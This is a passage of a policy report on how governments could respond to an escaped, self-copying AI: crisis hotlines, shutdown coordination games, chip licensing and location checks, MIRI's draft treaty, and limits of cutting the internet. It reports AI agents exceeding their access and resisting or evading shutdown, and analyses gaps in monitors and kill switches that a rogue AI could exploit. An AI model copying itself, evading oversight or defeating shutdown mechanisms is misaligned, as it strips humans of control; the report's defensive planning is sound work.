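| What triggers a report | Radiation that may cross a border and matter for safety there | Two of four questions answered "yes"; a few diseases always | Not defined in public |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | None published |
| Who receives it | Affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency | WHO | No agency named |
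| Who declares an emergency | Nobody | WHO director-general | Nobody |
| Penalty for silence | None | None | None announced |

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting between the West and China, according to Wickham's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* notes that neither Washington nor Beijing had by then announced whether the channel between them was working.

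The US and Chinese armed forces are negotiating separately. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and a working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Progress has been slow because officials in the US administration disagree, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Even a signed memorandum wouldn't guarantee that either side would answer a call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

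### Making the channel useful

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need a shared threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to run the channel. He sees an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

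Triolo's trigger is better for an escaped system, because waiting for a hospital to close would waste the period in which a response is easiest. But his trigger would also produce many more calls, and staff who receive one every week may stop treating them as urgent. It would help to have two levels, with technical staff exchanging routine reports of unauthorised access and only cases with signs of copying or resistance going to senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the leaders of both countries quickly.

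Chatham House, a British think tank, proposes drafting whole agreements in advance. States would settle the scope, main obligations and wording before a crisis, and leave harder questions such as burden-sharing until the agreement enters into force. The drafts would be modular, so that governments could pick the parts that fit the crisis. Crossing an agreed "red line" would activate particular protocols. Diplomats would also keep back-channels open, because meetings that require everyone's consent are too slow for an emergency.

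Chatham House's main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limited a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A US-led draft existed years before governments were ready to adopt it. This is good evidence that drafts speed up diplomacy, but even that process was far slower than an AI emergency would allow. For the first hours, governments need an agreement already in force. Prepared drafts are better suited to later work, such as negotiating the terms of a restart.

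Chatham House also wants rapid-response teams of technical experts, based in the international network of AI safety institutes. It recommends starting with allies, who already share intelligence. Starting with allies is realistic, but it leaves out the case in which copies of the AI are in China and the evidence is in California, or the reverse. At the least, Chinese and American technicians should meet before a crisis, so that they know whom to believe when a message arrives.

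### Why each side might wait for the other

Suppose copies of a hostile AI are running in two countries, and each government must decide whether to shut down its data centres without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B shuts down | B keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **A shuts down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A keeps running** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

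If countries A and B both shut down their data centres, they stop the AI. If only A does so, it loses its data centres while the AI survives in B. B then does fairly well for a time, because the AI has lost half its machines and A, its rival, has lost its computing.

Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will shut down. On average A gets 10*p* from shutting down, and 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 2 from keeping its machines running. Shutting down is better if

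10*p* > 4*p* + 2, or equivalently *p* > 1/3.

The same holds for B. Two outcomes are therefore stable. If each expects the other to shut down, both will, because 10 is better than 6. If each expects the other to keep running, neither will shut down, because 2 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but a hare alone. Two governments that want to stop the AI could still fail because neither trusts the other to act.

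Talking is of limited help, because B would promise to shut down whatever it intended. Even if B secretly intends to keep running, it gets 6 if A shuts down and only 2 if A doesn't. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990. A promise still helps if both sides are honest but confused, because it tells A which plan B has in mind and its timing.

Verification changes more. Suppose A thinks B is only 25% likely to shut down, which is too low. Inspectors in B's data centres then report that the operators are preparing to do it, and such reports are right 80% of the time whatever B intends. The probability rises to

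(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 57%,

which is well above one third. Inspection can therefore be quite unreliable and still be worth having.

The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If reserves of food and power made a lone shutdown less painful, raising its payoff from 0 to 1, the threshold would fall from one third to one fifth. If the payoff for keeping machines running while the rival shut down were 9 instead of 6, the threshold would rise from one third to two thirds. If that payoff were 12, a government would do better to keep its machines running, however much it trusted its rival.

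The last case is plausible. After Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Governments that think this way need to be convinced that they can't win the race with an AI nobody controls, and no verification scheme will convince them of that.

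The model has only two players, but an emergency may involve many. If five other countries must all shut down and each decides independently, each must be about 80% likely to shut down for there to be a one-third chance that all five do (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The model also treats each government as a single player, although a country's ministries and companies may want different things. It assumes that the emergency is real and that both sides agree it is. Most importantly, it omits the AI itself, which could forge an inspector's report or tell each government that the other has backed out.

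### Switching off together and back on again

When governments shut down data centres to stop a hostile AI, the largest step probably has to come first and happen everywhere at once. Countries that distrust each other often disarm in stages, which builds trust and limits what each side risks. Closing data centres this way, with each country shutting a tenth and waiting for confirmation before shutting the next, would be dangerous because the AI could use each pause to move to the machines still running.

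To shut down simultaneously, governments need to agree on a time. If the AI can block their messages, they face what computer scientists call the two generals' problem. Government A proposes noon and government B confirms, but B can't know that its confirmation arrived unless A acknowledges it, and A then can't know that its acknowledgement arrived. No number of messages makes both sides certain. A plan could work without that certainty by specifying that a joint declaration starts a clock and that everyone shuts down three hours later, with no further message needed. Cancelling would require a signed order from both sides, so that neither the AI nor a single government could stop the clock alone.

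Compliance is easiest to check at large sites. A big data centre uses as much electricity as a town, and satellites can detect the heat it gives off. Inspectors can read its meters, and engineers abroad can test whether its machines still respond. A few hundred chips in an ordinary office building would be much harder to find.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI systems inspect a rival's facilities and report only whether it is complying, so that no human inspector learns any secrets. This might work well in normal times. During an emergency with a hostile AI, however, nobody could be sure of the AI inspectors, so people would have to do the inspections themselves.

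After a shutdown, the first country to switch its data centres back on could take customers from the others, so each would be tempted to declare its own machines clean. Governments should agree beforehand on what proof is needed that machines are clean, and bring back equal shares of their computing in each round, with the other side's inspectors present. Hospitals and water systems need to be exempt from the shutdown, on a list that the governments exchange before the crisis. Otherwise, each side would learn only during the shutdown that the other considered much of its own economy essential.

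### What armed forces would have to do

Companies and utilities would carry out most of the shutdown. Armed forces would have four jobs of their own, only one of which resembles ordinary military work.

**Command and communications.** Commanders need a way to give orders that doesn't rely on networks the AI may control. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 is a good model. It carried text rather than speech, and its operators encrypted the messages with one-time pads that each country delivered through its embassy. Text is more attractive now that software can imitate a leader's voice.

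A one-time pad hides a message but does not prove who sent it. If an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted text, the same bit flips in the decrypted message. An AI that guessed the wording could therefore change the hour of a shutdown without learning the key. To prevent this, the sender can add a short check code, computed from the message and a second secret key that is also used only once. With a suitable 64-bit code, an attacker without the key has about one chance in 18 quintillion of forging a valid message, however intelligent it is. Couriers would have to deliver the keys in advance, and officers would need to practise with radios and paper.

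**Weapons.** Crews would disconnect drones, missile launchers and targeting software from shared networks and operate them by hand, or not at all. Some commanders may be out of practice at working without software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. Nuclear forces are the hardest case, because leaders who disconnect their early-warning systems can no longer tell whether they are under attack. A country that isolates its air defences while others do not is also exposed, so armed forces face a version of the two-state game and would do better to act at the same time.

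**Infrastructure.** Soldiers can guard power stations and telephone exchanges, bring fuel to hospitals and escort engineers to manual switches. Armies already do similar work after earthquakes. If people followed Metreweli's advice to "stock up on the basics", troops would have fewer households to supply.

A country that cuts its own networks, recalls its officers and puts its forces on alert looks much like one preparing to attack. It would need to tell other countries the reason first, and the warning would have to reach the people who watch for attacks. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile from a US submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the crews.

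Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow must give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the planned date and the launch and impact areas. A country could use a similar notice to announce that it will cut its electricity at a certain hour and that its missile forces will stay where they are. Such notice would matter even more for the most extreme proposals, such as disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which rivals could easily mistake for the start of a nuclear war.

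The US and Russian armed forces have prepared together for computer failures before. At the end of 1999, both governments worried that the "millennium bug", a fault in how older software stored dates, might cause false missile warnings. Russian and American officers sat together at an air force base in Colorado, watching the same warning data into the new year. A similar joint centre for AI emergencies would be cheap and would give each side colleagues who could vouch that a strange order was genuine. However, a crisis in relations might lead either government to withdraw its officers when they were most needed.

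### Acting inside another country

If the other government refuses or doesn't answer, the United Nations Charter still forbids force against that state except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A rogue AI running in a country's data centres isn't an attack by that country. Some governments claim a right to use force where the local authorities are "unwilling or unable" to stop a threat, as the United States did in Syria, but many others reject this.

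The greater danger is that the target country could mistake the operation for the start of a surprise attack. Both could begin by disabling its data centres, and perhaps the power stations that supply them, which may also serve its hospitals and armed forces. Its leaders would have minutes to decide whether to believe the attacker's explanation. If the attacker had misidentified the source of the threat, the leaders' anger would be justified. A hostile AI could deliberately cause such a mistake by planting evidence that led one nuclear power to attack another's data centres.

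Two governments could agree in advance on a list of sites and measures that each would accept in a declared emergency, such as the other side blocking traffic from a named data centre. Few would agree to bombing, and the list might be short, but the measures on it would not come as a surprise.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different form of mutual restraint, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to strike first. They believe the threat of AI sabotage already exists, because data centres are easy to attack and very hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

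"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that states could use to stop a rival's dangerous AI project. It starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a model while it trains, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep the standoff between rivals stable, the paper recommends that states explain the ladder's steps to each other, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. Rivals could also share off-switches.

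The main objection, made in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that the threat isn't credible without nuclear weapons. A cyberattack may delay a project by weeks, but the developer can restore its files from backups and move the work to another site. Destroying all the sites would mean a large war, and a government that believes its rival would not start one has no reason to stop its project. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would suffice. They may be right that cyberattacks would delay a project, but it is much less clear that repeated delays would stop a government determined to win.

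A threat of sabotage also restrains only governments. It might prevent an emergency by discouraging a reckless project, but an AI that has already escaped loses little when someone destroys the data centre it came from. Preparing for sabotage could also make the response harder. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which gives attackers cover. If states routinely disguised attacks as malfunctions, investigators who found a model behaving strangely would have to ask whether a rival had tampered with it, and the rival would have good reason to deny it. Corrupting a model's weights might also make the model harder to control, not just less capable.

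The shared off-switch is the part of the proposal that a response plan could use, because it works with the consent of the country where the machines are. It would still leave copies of the superintelligence on machines that neither government had listed.

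## Switching off AI models, chips and data centres

Governments can try to stop a rogue AI without cutting off a whole country's internet or electricity. The company that runs the model can shut it down, a cloud provider can switch off the machines it rents out, and a state can close a data centre. Future chips might also need regular licence renewals to keep working.

### What a company can stop by itself

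The developer can usually act fastest, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models within hours in June 2026. But withdrawing a model from customers doesn't stop the copies a developer runs for its own research, such as those behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Before the attack, OpenAI closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on the hacking tests. The company now requires these monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during a test or during reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour.

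OpenAI's methods for stopping a model are less advanced than its methods for detecting problems. To meet its 30-minute limit for severe alerts, OpenAI relies on staff to pause the activity. In August 2026 it was still working on a system that would end a test automatically if staff did not respond, and on a tool to halt every test of a given kind across the company. It ultimately aimed to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but had not built them.

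In August, OpenAI reported the results of running its new monitors on records of the attack. These tests covered detection, so they don't show that an automatic shutdown would work on agents that are resisting it. On 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an agent with that access might be able to disable a shutdown tool running there. The tool would need its own machines and credentials that the agents cannot reach.

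OpenAI has at least shown that it will stop valuable work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. However, this was an orderly pause after the danger had passed, which is much easier than stopping agents in the middle of an attack.

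Anthropic has focused on using AI to spot sabotage. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. The research group METR spent three weeks attacking this system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has fixed, according to Axios. Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. This should work well on an agent that has only the credentials its owner gave it. But OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and blocking the agents' own accounts would not have cancelled those.

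Many companies that use agents may have nothing comparable. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, the company behind the survey, sells data security products and so benefits from such findings, but it had predicted a figure of only 60%.

### Cloud providers and data centres

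A cloud provider may be able to stop a model when its developer can't or won't. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A provider can suspend an account or switch off the machines, probably within minutes, even if a rogue AI has taken over the developer's systems.

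Providers would have difficulty knowing which machines to stop. A provider knows who pays for a machine but often not what runs on it, and a rogue AI could rent machines from several providers under stolen identities. If a provider can't find the right accounts, it has to choose between missing some copies of the AI and stopping all its customers' AI work.

Better records of who rents computing power would help, and a US rule of November 2026 may produce some. As ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that don't answer questions about their customers are treated as potentially in violation. But the rule is meant to slow Chinese AI development, and it does not currently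 cover data centres inside the United States. A cluster just below the limit could also run about 95 copies of a model that needs eight H100s.

Shutting down the whole data centre avoids having to find the right account. The operator's staff would normally do this on orders from the state, and it could take minutes or hours depending on how carefully they protect other customers' data. If they refuse, cutting the outside electricity supply may not be enough, because large data centres have batteries and generators. Officials also need to know where the site is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its public map of large AI data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI computing. Governments can find more sites from planning and electricity records, but they would have to do so before an emergency.

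### Who has the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million were probably running, since new chips take months to install.

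The total has grown a lot since. Figures in Voronoi's *Ranked* imply that manufacturers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales kept growing at that rate, the total reached about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. This rough projection doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

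Ownership of AI computing power is very concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. By its count, Google alone had about a quarter, and Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

The companies that develop the leading models use much less than this. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, probably less than half of the AI computing power then running. A shutdown order addressed only to leading developers would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips on, and an order to the five largest chip owners would stop far more.

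A shutdown also depends on where the chips are, because a government can send police only to buildings on its own territory. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share of new computing rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average. The two governments thus have authority over roughly four fifths of the world's AI computing, which would make a global shutdown easier if they cooperated.

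### What would remain if the largest owners complied

Suppose the five largest owners switched off every AI chip they own, anywhere in the world, and nobody else did. How many copies of a large model could the remaining chips run? The estimate needs several assumptions:

- The world has 20 million H100-equivalents, all of them running.
- The five companies own 71% of them.
- One copy needs eight H100-equivalents. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes if each weight is compressed to half a byte.
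- The rogue AI can take over every remaining chip, and the chips are grouped so that each set of eight can work together.

If *S* is the number of chips, *f* the share that people switch off and *k* the number that each copy needs, the number of copies is

*S* × (1 − *f*) / *k* = 20,000,000 × 0.29 / 8 = 725,000.

| Who switches off | Share stopped | H100-equivalents left | Possible copies |
|---|---|---|---|
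| Five largest owners | 71% | 5,800,000 | 725,000 |
| Those five and all Chinese companies | 76% | 4,800,000 | 600,000 |
| Almost everyone | 99% | 200,000 | 25,000 |
| All but one chip in a thousand | 99.9% | 20,000 | 2,500 |

The first result is an upper limit, since most of the remaining chips would be busy and many owners would notice a takeover. That limit would fall to 435,000 copies if only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and to about 90,000 if each copy needed 64 chips. With the 42 million H100-equivalents projected for September 2026 and the same ownership shares, it would rise to more than 1.5 million copies.

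The number of copies also understates how much work they could do, because one copy can handle many requests at once, acting as many agents. Newer chips are particularly good at this. In Epoch AI's model, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can serve eight times as many agent requests as the older H200, although its advantage in raw speed is much smaller. A test with a real model reached only about half the predicted rate, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The number of agents could therefore easily be several times higher or lower than a count of chips suggests.

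None of this changes the main result that a rogue AI could still run a great many copies after most chips were shut down. To cap it at 2,000 copies, the limit in the earlier example of copying, people would have to switch off 99.92% of all H100-equivalents, leaving 16,000.

### Chips that need permission to run

Reaching a figure like 99.92% would be much easier if nobody had to find the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid "operating license". In one version, an authority would sign a digital licence with an expiry date, and the chip would check the signature and stop when the licence ran out. The authority would shut chips down by not renewing their licences. This would work even on smuggled chips, whichever AI model they were running.

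Shorter licences allow a faster shutdown. If licences last 30 days and the renewal dates are spread evenly, half the chips will still be running 15 days after the authority stops renewing. Daily licences would be fast enough for most emergencies. But a fault at the licensing authority could then stop most of the world's AI chips within a day, and a rogue AI that stole the signing key could license its own chips indefinitely. Dividing the key among several countries would make theft harder, though any of them might then be able to block renewals for political reasons.

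A location check is less ambitious. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s / 2 = 1,500 km

from the server. A dishonest owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away but can't speed it up to make the chip seem closer. Like the one-time pad, the method relies on a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. An attacker could still extract the key from the chip and answer from another machine near the server. A location check also doesn't switch anything off, and a chip that is disconnected from the internet won't answer.

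Location checks are the more mature of the two. In December 2025 Nvidia presented optional software that helps data-centre operators track their chips, including their location. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips. Nvidia opposes putting kill switches in chips, and argued in August 2025 that hackers could exploit them. This is a serious objection, but it applies to any remote shutdown mechanism. Such a mechanism is worthwhile only if the protection it adds outweighs the vulnerability it creates.

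Versions of the licensing technology already exist, but the Center for a New American Security says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. A government therefore could not use a licence in 2026 to reliably stop a chip against its owner's wishes.

Older chips would remain a problem even if every new chip had such controls. The world's total AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, chips without the controls would make up 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. But their number would hardly fall, because owners keep chips for several years. Tens of millions of H100-equivalents could still run without permission.

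### MIRI's off switch and draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a worldwide shutdown comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian research organisation where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity halt AI development on demand. This infrastructure would consist mostly of chip records, monitoring, laws and agreements between states.

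MIRI wants the off switch so that governments can halt the development of more capable AI for a long time, perhaps decades. It argues that even people who oppose a halt should want the ability to impose one. MIRI's *Summary* describes a scenario in which a lesser AI disaster leads governments to agree to a short pause and then to a lasting moratorium. It cautions that governments may never get such a warning, and that the infrastructure could take years to build.

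A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how a halt would work. A coalition led by the United States and China would set limits on the number of computing operations used to train a model:

- above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and monitoring
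- below 10²², it is free

The treaty's upper limit is strict enough that it would forbid training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The US FRONTIER Act covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit.

The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and medium-sized companies. To find the chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the monitored chips until the coalition developed tamper-resistant on-chip controls.

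The limit on chips is low so that someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could break the ban on large training runs only very slowly. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 16 of them working at half that speed would perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

The limit does much less to stop a model that already exists. Sixteen chips could run two copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, and the treaty would allow any number of such clusters as long as they were separate. In an emergency, the treaty would help most by providing a list of large sites and inspectors already inside them, who could confirm within hours that the machines were off.

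Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will to do so doesn't exist. They also accept that it would end the US lead in AI, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. The restrictions on research may be the treaty's most intrusive part. They are included because better algorithms could make smaller training runs dangerous.

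The off switch still needs an emergency plan. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, including what a suitable emergency response would be. MIRI's infrastructure would make a response much easier, but somebody would still have to decide which sites to close in the first few hours.

### What a shutdown would miss

Open-weight models have no provider that can withdraw them. OpenAI expects such models to be as capable soon as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A search for matching file hashes would miss slightly altered weights, and a chip designed to reject particular models would probably fail to block them. Governments would have to shut down the hardware or accept that some copies will keep running. They would also need to leave some machines on for the defenders, since Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the attack.

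The chip totals above also leave out consumer hardware, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips from five large designers. Even before ChatGPT's release in 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

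This probably overstates the problem for the largest models. A good gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a 500-gigabyte model would need at least 21 of them, and home internet connections are too slow for 21 scattered cards to work together well. But a small model can fit on one card. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion weights, which take up 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. It copied itself in a third of Palisade's attempts, although it ran on a data-centre chip there.

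Smuggled chips are powerful enough for large models, and their owners have good reason to hide them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 would be enough to run 82,500 copies of a model at eight per copy. Trade records can reveal that chips are missing, but not which buildings they are in. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion.

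Armed forces also keep their computing secret, and few would let a rival's inspectors check that it was off. They would want to keep it running in case another country took advantage of the emergency. A plan could exempt military systems that have no connection to outside networks, which would be harder for a rogue AI to reach. The exemption would be safe only if those systems really were isolated, and other governments would have to rely on the owner's assurance that they were.

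Finally, a state may refuse to take part. If China refused, and had 10% of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the worked example, the chips there could run 250,000 copies. Foreign operators could still switch off data centres outside China, which ChinaTalk estimates provide about a fifth of Chinese companies' AI computing. China would also struggle to expand its computing quickly, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026. A small country's refusal could be a problem too, because a single site with 8,000 H100-equivalents could run 1,000 copies.

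### Whether a partial shutdown would be enough

The world's AI chips cannot all be shut down today. Nobody has a full list of them, those already in use can't be stopped remotely without their owners' help, and no agreement obliges governments to act. Most large data centres could in principle be shut down if the American and Chinese governments both ordered it and the operators obeyed.

How much a shutdown would achieve depends on where the copies are. If they are spread evenly over the world's chips and the five largest owners switch off all of theirs, 29% of the copies survive. Returning to the original number takes log₂(1 / 0.29) ≈ 1.8 doublings, or about 21 hours if the copies double every 12 hours. The shutdown would therefore gain less than a day, while taking away most of the world's AI services at great economic cost.

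This calculation is too pessimistic for an early response. One day after its escape, the system in the earlier example has only 40 copies, which would need 320 chips. If responders know where the copies are running, a few cloud providers could stop them all without a wider shutdown. Good records and a quick warning may therefore be more useful than the ability to close thousands of data centres.

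Besides removing copies, a broad shutdown would leave fewer machines for a rogue AI to take over and put the owners of the rest on their guard. It could also keep the AI from training a more capable successor, which takes far more chips in one place than running a copy does. For preventing such training, the size of a site matters more than who owns it. SpaceX has the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but is not one of the five largest owners, so a plan covering only those five would leave Colossus 2 running.

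A partial shutdown would probably be enough against a recently escaped system that needs data-centre chips, provided that people act within the first days and keep searching for surviving copies. It would not be enough against a swarm of small models on consumer devices, and could help the swarm by stopping the defenders' AI tools. An entrenched superintelligence would probably have prepared for the loss of the largest data centres. If it had, governments could disable the remaining machines only by cutting the networks and power supplies they depend on.

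## Cutting networks and power across the world

Cutting off a region's network or electricity affects every machine there, including those nobody suspects the rogue AI is using. Governments might therefore consider it once an AI has spread too far to trace, but it would hurt a great many people who have nothing to do with the AI.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that threatens an imminent catastrophe. He examines a global internet shutdown, nuclear explosions high above the Earth, and AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, although he thinks they would probably be better wherever responders know which sites matter.

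### Why the internet has no off switch

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run separately by phone companies, universities, cloud providers and many others. No central office directs the traffic between them. Each network sends its neighbours a list of the addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass this on, and every network chooses its routes from the lists it receives. The rules for these exchanges are called the Border Gateway Protocol. When a cable breaks, the lists change and traffic usually moves to another route within minutes.

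A dozen or so very large networks, called Tier 1 providers, can reach the whole internet without paying anyone else to carry their traffic. Vermeer estimates that nearly the entire internet would become unreachable if all of them withdrew their routes at once. But the US government would have to control almost all of these companies simultaneously, and many are based abroad. Other networks' monitoring systems would probably treat the withdrawal as a fault and try to reverse it. Disrupting a single provider has less effect than its size suggests. When a faulty update disrupted the American Tier 1 provider CenturyLink for about five hours in August 2020, the internet company Cloudflare measured a fall of only 3.5% in worldwide traffic.

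Withdrawing routes also leaves the cables connected, so an AI that controlled enough routers might set up its own routes between the machines it had taken over. Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI would probably succeed.

The domain name system looks like an easier target. It turns a name such as wikipedia.org into the numerical address that routers use. To look up an unfamiliar name, a server first contacts a root server, which supplies the address of the servers for .org. One of those then supplies the address of the servers for wikipedia.org. Twelve organisations operate the root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries.

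The 12 operators together, though, run nearly 2,000 installations around the world, and most lookups never reach them because other servers keep copies of recent answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day, by which time the rogue AI in the earlier copying example would have four times as many copies. Network administrators can also keep the whole root file, which is public and only a couple of megabytes, and an AI could do the same.

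Domain names exist for people's convenience, and a program that already has a numerical address doesn't need them. Criminal networks of hijacked computers have passed instructions directly from machine to machine for nearly twenty years, partly so that police can't stop them by seizing a domain. Shutting down the root servers would cut people off from bank and hospital websites but might not hinder the AI at all.

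The remaining option is to physically disconnect the equipment. Networks connect to each other in buildings called internet exchange points, where each network runs a cable to shared equipment. More than 1,000 of these exchanges connect at least two networks. Undersea cables carry over 99% of the traffic between continents, and more than 600 were in use or planned in early 2025. Anchors, fishing gear and undersea landslides damage these cables 150 to 200 times a year, but most users never notice.

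A few internet exchanges carry far more traffic than the rest. Vermeer thinks losing the 10 to 20 largest, together with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Disrupting more would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Satellites, land cables and the private links between large companies would still work, so he thinks complete physical disconnection could not be done in time to be useful. An AI with copies in several data centres of one cloud company might use that company's private network and never need a public exchange.

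### How little of the network an AI needs

Gruetzemacher replies that a complete shutdown isn't necessary because disrupting part of the network would hinder a rogue AI, although he expects its copies to keep spreading around the world. The size of the effect depends on what the AI needs to send.

The time to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 500 gigabytes, or 4,000 gigabits. Sending it takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes, at 1 gigabit per second, which is an ordinary speed for a server. At 10 megabits per second, a plausible speed for a poor satellite link, it takes about 4.6 days.

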